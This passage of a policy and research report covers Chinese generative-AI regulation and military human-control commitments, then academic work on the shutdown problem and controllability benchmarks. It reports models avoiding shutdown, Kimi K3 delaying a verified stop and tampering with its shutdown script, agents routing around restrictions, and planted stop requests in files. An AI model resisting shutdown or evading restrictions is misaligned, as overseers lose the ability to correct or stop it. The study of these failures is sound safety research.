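|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products for the Chinese public | Exempt research and services not offered to the mainland public |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its accuracy | Providers must take effective steps to improve its quality |
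| Security assessment | Every public service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |

The changes removed promises that no language model developer could keep. They also let companies experiment internally without first meeting the rules for a public service. The CAC thus loosened the requirements that most threatened development, but it kept the political ones, including the ban on content such as incitement to subvert state power.

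#### What a developer has to show

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) was the first document to explain in detail what would count as passing the security assessment. A fuller national standard replaced it as the main reference in November 2025. The new standard is formally voluntary, but it supports regulators' filing and testing work, so ignoring it is risky for companies.

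The 2025 standard includes these tests:

- If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use that source for training.
- At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions.
- The developer must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second group covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

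To pass under the 2024 guidance, a model had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it was supposed to answer. The second limit discourages developers from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

A model can meet the 5% limit on refusals without giving useful answers, for example by replying to a question about Chinese history with an official slogan. The limit is not comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates on ordinary traffic, because the Chinese test uses deliberately sensitive questions.

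The 2025 standard became more demanding between its May 2024 draft and the final text. According to the translators' introduction, the final version added much more detail on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data unless developers have permission to use them. The translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

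The standard requires monitoring and emergency procedures, but its numerical thresholds concern data and content. It sets no maximum time for stopping a model and no pass mark for obeying a stop command. A company can therefore show that a chatbot avoids forbidden topics without showing that anyone could interrupt it during a long task.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The framework addresses human control more directly, but it is only advisory. The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

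Version 2.0, from September 2025, added "preventing loss of control" as a governing principle. It recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards project, explains that the new version also graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

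A circuit breaker is a form of runtime assurance, so it needs a safe fallback. For example, an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may need to finish or reverse the transfer before it stops. A model that tampers with its shutdown script could also defeat a breaker that runs on the same computer.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, with more attention to agents and robots. It encourages regulators to use sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may make mistakes without the usual consequences. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Wen argues that safeguards should match the level of risk, which would avoid imposing the heaviest requirements on harmless products.

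Advice can quickly become rules in China. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling rules. But labels are much easier to check than circuit breakers, so the speed of the labelling rules is weak evidence that the framework's advice on human control will become rules as quickly.

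### Rules for agents in 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued their first policy devoted to AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers and regulators should distinguish between three kinds of decision:

- those that only the user may make
- those that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- those that the agent may make by itself

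Users must always be able to know what the agent decides and have the final say. For an agent assisting a dental practice, ending a patient's treatment might belong to the first group, sending a bill to the second, and moving a reminder by an hour to the third. The policy does not sort such examples itself. If regulators put too many actions in the second group, users may approve requests without reading them.

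In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms. Much of it consists of instructions to officials to "study" or "explore" measures, so developers' exact duties depend on later standards. The policy is also an industrial plan that promotes agents in manufacturing, finance, courts and public security.

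A standard followed in June. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that it gives agents a common system of digital identities and aims to lower costs and improve security. Control and performance may support each other here, because a shared identity system could make harmful actions easier to trace and help agents from different companies work together.

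The first binding rules covered a narrower group of products. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes measures on human-like AI that five agencies issued in April and took effect on 15 July. The December draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The final rules appear stricter, since *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the specialist newsletter AI Safety in China, reports a ban on AI partners for minors.

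In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight aims, including better security and internal oversight but also faster deployment in industry. China still has no general AI law. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI but mainly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening supervision.

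### What the requirements cost

The best measurements concern content control. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the companies also used different training data and methods. It covers only political questions, so it provides little evidence of how often the models refuse ordinary tasks.

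Content control may also affect tasks unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive terms. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had this side effect, but did not test that explanation by training a model with and without the political material.

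There is less evidence about delays. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the regulators' first test for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjustment. This is one company's experience, and there seems to be no public record of how long approvals take on average or how many models fail.

Efforts to reduce dependence on foreign chips have also caused delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips. Persistent technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the release. The government might still consider the delay worthwhile, because experience with domestic chips would be more valuable if the United States cut off the supply of foreign ones.

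Nobody appears to have measured how much human control slows Chinese agents or reduces the number of tasks they complete. The nearest case is from two popular services, Doubao and Qwen, which closed their custom agents on the day the rules for human-like AI took effect. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao gave "product adjustment" as the reason. An analyst suggested that the reasons were both safety compliance and a wish to spend less on an unprofitable business. Some users lost companions they had talked to for a long time, but the closure can't be attributed to regulation alone.

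Strict content control also does not guarantee protection against attackers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. The centre belongs to a rival government and tested models that are now old. But AI Safety in China reports a similar concern from a Chinese state-affiliated think tank, which found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

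Chinese officials acknowledge gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, calls for regular professional tests to check safety guardrails and detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Without such tests, the authorities can't know how much control they gain for any performance they give up.

### Human control of weapons

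China uses similar language about weapons. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, it said that weapon systems must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. It also urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. The paper does not include a test for human control or a way to check whether a country complies.

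The commitment is narrower than it first appears. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them by five features:

1. They are lethal.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and injure indiscriminately.
5. They learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

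If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, a drone that chooses its own targets is not covered if it has a working stop command. Few armies would want a weapon that had all five. A 2022 Chinese paper explicitly separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them. Like the Pentagon's directive, this distinction does not rule out fully autonomous weapons.

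#### Speed in Chinese military writing

Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have long seen a conflict between human control and speed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes PLA thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. People would then have to supervise machines or leave some decisions entirely to them. The argument is the same as the one for Patriot's automatic mode, but it applies to much of a war rather than only to missile defence.

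Other Chinese specialists doubt that the technology is ready. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. These articles show what officers and researchers argue about, but they are not orders, and an author may exaggerate a weakness to win funding to fix it.

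The Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in command. The PLA's founding principle is that the Party controls the gun, and a machine that makes strategic decisions by itself would weaken that control. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an "AI commander" with full authority over virtual forces in war games, but had confined it to the laboratory. But this kind of political control concerns who gives the orders, and it allows a great deal of autonomy in the weapons that carry them out.

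#### The 2024 nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still analyse satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, China's early-warning satellites can reportedly alert a command centre within three to four minutes of an enemy missile launch. A leader would still have perhaps 25 minutes before a long-range missile arrived, but would depend heavily on the machines' output, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

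#### AI in command systems

Since then, there has been public evidence of the PLA's strong interest in AI for command, but much less about its actual use. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that the military wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, among many other uses. These requests show what units hoped to buy, but not whether the systems work or commanders rely on them.

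Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. A commander who checked each result for even ten seconds would need almost 28 hours, so most of the time saved would be lost unless the commander trusted a summary. Human control in such a system depends on which scenarios the software presents.

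In September 2026 China's deputy representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, again called for restraint, urging governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Rivals can't verify that China follows this advice itself, and in a race model they have little reason to slow down in response to a promise they can't verify.

### Restraint or declaration

The case that the requirements restrain deployment is strongest for services offered to the public in China. Providers of influential chatbots must pass an assessment, and regulators can order them to correct or withdraw a product. The Party also has a selfish reason to take human control seriously because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too.

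The case that the formula is mainly declaratory is stronger for agents and weapons. The framework is voluntary, the policy on agents leaves most details for later, and the military commitments have no tests or inspectors. Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

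Many Chinese experts defend this order of priorities. According to Geopolitechs, they think American fears depend on an agent having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit its computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. But those limits work only if the agent can't get around them, and Kimi K3's behaviour in the British sandbox is a reason not to assume that it can't.

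A mandatory standard would be better evidence of restraint than another declaration. It could require developers to interrupt an agent at random points during long tasks, publish how often it stopped safely, and keep it out of sensitive sectors if it failed. China already tests chatbots' answers in roughly this way, with question banks and pass marks. If regulators tested shutdown similarly, they would also produce the missing figures on how much human control reduces performance.

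## Agents designed to accept shutdown: can control be written into the goal?

A stop command gives people control only if the agent does not work around it. A capable agent could copy itself to another computer, hide what it is doing or persuade its operator not to use the command, and many goals give it a reason to do so. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to design goals that remove this reason. Several designs work in theory, but they depend on a competent overseer or reduce performance in some situations. In experiments on language models, one of these designs has made models less likely to delay their own shutdown, but most of the models still usually delay it.

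### Why a goal is a reason to stay switched on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument in one line: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of delivering coffee if it leaves its off switch alone, because someone might press it, and a 99% chance if it disables the switch first. A robot that simply maximises the chance of coffee will disable the switch. It needs no fear of death, and nobody has to program it to protect itself. (In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses it, which implies nothing about feelings.)

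Philosophers disagree about how widely the argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying on could help it get the coffee but still conflict with its goals as a whole. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most possible goals. These objections weaken the prediction that real agents will resist shutdown, but they are less useful to a designer, who needs evidence that a particular agent won't resist.

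Experiments have found some resistance to shutdown, though part of it may be confusion. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared.

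### What a specification has to say

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that meets three requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A dental assistant that never sends a message would meet the first two requirements, so the third is needed to rule out useless designs. The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed rules out an agent that misbehaves to get switched off. Thorstad drops this ban because an agent whose next action would be disastrous ought to encourage people to stop it.

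Other definitions are stricter. Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2015, also wanted agents that do not deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and stay correctable as they change. In *Human Control* (2023), a system counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have shut down too, so an assistant that obeys the button but leaves a copy running elsewhere would not qualify.

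### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have its own reason to leave its off switch alone in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for its owner, but it is uncertain how much a planned action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

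Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Wait for an owner who always judges correctly | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting, because the owner stops the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational owner is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The benefit comes entirely from the owner's judgement. If something random, such as lightning, operated the switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

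Real owners make mistakes. If she errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.7(1-e)\times 10 \;-\; 0.3e\times 20 \;=\; 7-13e$$

This exceeds 1 until *e* reaches about 46%, so the owner is worth consulting even if her judgment is barely better than a coin toss. Consulting her is worthwhile at such high error rates only because the robot is so unsure whether the action is good. The table keeps the payoffs the same and raises the chance that the action is good.

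| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays until the owner's error rate reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that learns more about what its owner wants therefore needs a better overseer to justify waiting. Sometimes it should not wait at all. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

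Designers could keep a robot obedient by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this reduces performance. Suppose the action is good 99% of the time and the owner errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the owner's decision is then worth 8.89 and acting 9.7, so forced deference loses about 8% of the value. If the robot's confidence is misplaced and the true figure is 70%, waiting is worth 5.7 and acting only 1. Forced deference is therefore better on average if the chance that the robot is wrong in this way exceeds about 15%. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, excessive uncertainty reduced the robot's value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

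The game assumes that the robot already aims at its owner's good, which is much of what designers are unsure of achieving. It also assumes that the robot can learn only from the owner's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot may hold and any pattern of human error.

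### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley asks which patterns of preference would make an agent interfere with its shutdown button, without assuming that the agent wants what people want. He proves three theorems whose conditions each look harmless on their own.

| Condition | Meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options do not affect which of two the agent prefers | 1, 2, 3 |
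| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects changes nothing | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows | 1 |
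| Completeness | Of any two options, it prefers one or ranks them exactly equal | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only its success at each step and the time of shutdown matter | 3 |
| Patience | It sometimes accepts less now for more later | 3 |

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause a press. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. The theorem assumes that interfering uses no resources, so an agent with even a slight preference for running will interfere.

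The second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown. For a given shutdown time, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it ranks four facts with an early shutdown equal to three with a late one, it must prefer four with a late shutdown to either. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of early and late outcomes.

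The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. An agent that would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow will also give up 50 today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A more patient agent, willing to give up 100 today for the same 101, would give up 100 to keep the shutdown button unpressed. Designers could make the agent so impatient that interference is never worth the effort, but it would then also neglect any research that takes time to produce results.

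Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result of a seemingly simpler approach, training an agent to dislike tampering. An agent punished for blocking the shutdown button might learn to avoid only blocking it, and still tamper by using a decoy button, a misleading argument or another agent. Its aversion might also be too weak to restrain it when it has an unusually good opportunity.

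Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the shutdown request itself. Asking an agent to stop also gives it evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply, so it would no longer be indifferent to tampering. He compares this with his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The reply is convincing for agents that care about people's wishes, but Thornley wants a safeguard for cases where training has failed to produce that concern. His theorems show which conditions such a safeguard must violate, but not how many real agents satisfy those conditions.

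### An agent with no preference about when it stops

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents whose preferences violate Completeness. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Suppose an agent can produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3 before an early shutdown, or 9 or 7 before a late one. A POST agent always chooses 5 over 3 and 9 over 7, but it has no preference between the early 5 and the late 9, so it picks between them at random. It would still have no preference if the 9 became a 10, whereas an agent that valued the 5 and the 9 equally would then prefer the 10.

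Together with some other conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to change its chances of an early or late shutdown. In one test question that illustrates this, a model is writing a legal brief and can spend some of its time on a script that makes a late shutdown more likely.

| | Chance of late shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Average score |
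|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its average score writes the script to interfere with shutdown. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down compares outcomes only when shutdown happens at the same time. Writing the script makes the outcome worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent doesn't interfere.

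#### Training for neutrality

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents with a reward that discourages them from always choosing the same length. The agent repeats a task several times, and on attempt *i* it receives

$$R_i=\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *n* is the number of times it has already chosen that length, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long version three times and the short one once. The agent would now earn 0.90 for a perfect score on the long version and 1.11 for one on the short version, so it gains by switching.

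Two measures track the result. Usefulness is the agent's average score as a share of the best possible for the length it ended up with. Neutrality is the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them:

$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

When the agent has two lengths to choose from, neutrality is 1 if it chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

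The simplest agents moved around a grid collecting coins of different values, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The October version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these scores on new grids, for two standard learning methods.

| Learning method | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | Neutrality | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
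| A2C | Neutrality | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The neutral agents did better than ordinary agents on new grids but worse on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that making random choices kept the neutral agents from memorising those grids.

#### Language models

In October, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier language-model results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled options, and let the models reason before answering. They trained the models on 2,048 questions like the one about the analysis, in which a model chose both its shutdown time and the quality of its work. On new questions of this kind, neutrality rose from at most 0.06 with ordinary training to between 0.65 and 0.88, while usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

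The harder test used 500 questions that did not appear in training, similar to the one about the legal brief. In a second set of 300 questions, delaying shutdown brought a smaller gain. The table shows how often models gave something up to delay shutdown.

| Model | Main test: ordinary training | Main test: neutrality training | Small gain: ordinary training | Small gain: neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
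| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

All four models moved in the right direction, but on the main test each still gave something up to delay shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. The change does not look like mere randomness, because random answers would pull the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that in the second test. The models also still declined almost every option that lowered both their average score and their score at each length. However, they only made written choices about imagined shutdowns and did no long task that someone could interrupt.

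Neutrality also does not prevent an agent from creating other agents if that would help with its task. Cullen and colleagues expect people to notice these other agents, because a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide them.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad mainly objects that this measure of usefulness hides the loss of performance. In the analysis example, a neutral agent that picks an early analysis worth 5 and a late one worth 9 equally often averages 7, while an ordinary agent always gets 9. Both score 100% for usefulness, because each does the best possible work for however long it runs. If the late analysis were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would lose almost half the available value.

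Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average score is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but they reject it as a training target because it would teach agents to prefer later shutdowns. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and a deployed agent would seldom get to choose its shutdown time outright. It would lose only what it could have gained by sacrificing something to delay shutdown. For the legal brief, this lowers the result from 5.50 to 5.10, a loss of 7%.

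The loss can still be large when a late shutdown is far more valuable. If the late brief were worth 100, or 98 with the script, the neutral agent would average about 37 and the ordinary one about 74. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure the loss in future experiments. Part of it seems unavoidable, because an agent that never sacrifices anything to stay on won't do so even when the sacrifice would be worth it to its owner.

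### Control from outside the goal

Two other proposals focus less on the agent's goals. In 2023, Peter Kieseberg and colleagues offered "Controllable AI" as an alternative to the European ideal of trustworthy AI. Because complex models are hard to explain, the researchers proposed to concentrate on detecting and managing a loss of control. They wanted to secure such systems without sacrificing practical capabilities, but their proposal is conceptual and doesn't measure how much the controls would reduce performance.

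Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, give a more detailed specification. People must be able to interrupt, override, redirect and constrain a system while it runs, and it must work normally when they don't. This requires five properties:

- **Authority:** control signals outrank the task.
- **Interruptibility:** a stop takes effect in time, and the agent does not continue by another route.
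- **Runtime enforceability:** the system can block an action, instead of relying on training to discourage it.
- **Persistence:** a restriction stays in force over a long task.
- **Auditability:** a log records each intervention.

A layer of software between the model and its tools would supply most of these, much as runtime assurance does for aircraft. Li and colleagues present the design as a research target and have not tested it.

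Existing safeguards have been tested on ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 risky tasks. Each task combines a goal with a restriction, and the agent fails if it continues towards what the restriction forbids. An agent running on GPT-5.2 failed 63% of the time. Two kinds of add-on safeguard lowered this only to 58% and 59%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden goal.

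These figures support the claim that safeguards of this kind are weak, but they are limited evidence about shutdown in ordinary work. Li and colleagues built the tasks with techniques for tricking models into misbehaviour, so the scores partly measure resistance to tricks. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the main results include no ordinary tasks, which such an agent would fail.

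Li and colleagues accept that control can make a system less useful by causing needless refusals and interruptions. They argue that flexibility should come first when little is at stake, but that in high-risk work the harm from losing control may outweigh the occasional interruption. The off-switch game supports this reasoning, since the value of a check depends on how bad the worst actions are. A buyer would still need to know how much work the control layer prevents, and nobody can measure that until someone builds the layer.

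### Delay, abuse and stopping midway

Delay is a problem mainly for designs that wait for approval. In the off-switch game, waiting is worth 5.7 when the owner has a 10% error rate, so a robot should still wait unless the delay reduces that value by more than 4.7. When a missile is seconds away, the delay could mean losing everything. A shutdown button causes no delay until someone presses it, but someone has to be watching.

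Abuse is harder to prevent, because an agent that stops readily for its owner may also stop for a stranger. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *ShutdownMod*. They took recorded sessions of agents working, inserted a stop request partway through, and observed what a model did next. In the main tests, the model could check the operator's digital signature. In others, it had no way to tell who had sent the request. They also planted false requests in files that agents read while working. These results are from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of computer tasks.

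| Model | Did not obey a genuine request, no signature check | Did not obey a genuine request, check available | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |
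| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |

Without a signature check, models that obeyed their operator tended to obey impostors too. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also 23% of the genuine ones. With the check, it ignored none of the genuine requests, so much of the apparent conflict between obedience and security was due to missing information. A check should also help models reject planted requests, but those were tested only in runs without one.

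A signature proves who sent an order, but it doesn't prevent a rightful holder from misusing the switch. Requiring two people to agree would make misuse harder but emergencies more dangerous. If each person is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the other, a switch that requires both will fail almost 10% of the time. A switch that either person can use alone will fail only 0.25% of the time, but one dishonest holder can abuse it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that people may not agree on who the rightful holders are.

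Stopping midway can itself do harm. The off-switch game gives shutdown a value of 0, but a car that stops in a motorway lane or a half-finished software update may be worse than that. If every stop has a value of −5, waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.0 instead of 5.7. Waiting remains better than acting at once until the value of a stop falls to about −14.

An agent may also use unfinished work as a reason to continue. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request but postponed shutting down because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. The researchers count this as disobedience, although many operators would have wanted the repair. When a request warned that the budget was nearly used up and told the model to stop, Kimi K3 instead tried to apply its repair before the budget ran out.

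Operators could avoid some of this by stating in advance whether "stop" means halting immediately, finishing the current step or undoing it. They would also need a time limit that the agent can't extend, with separate software to cut off its access when the time runs out.
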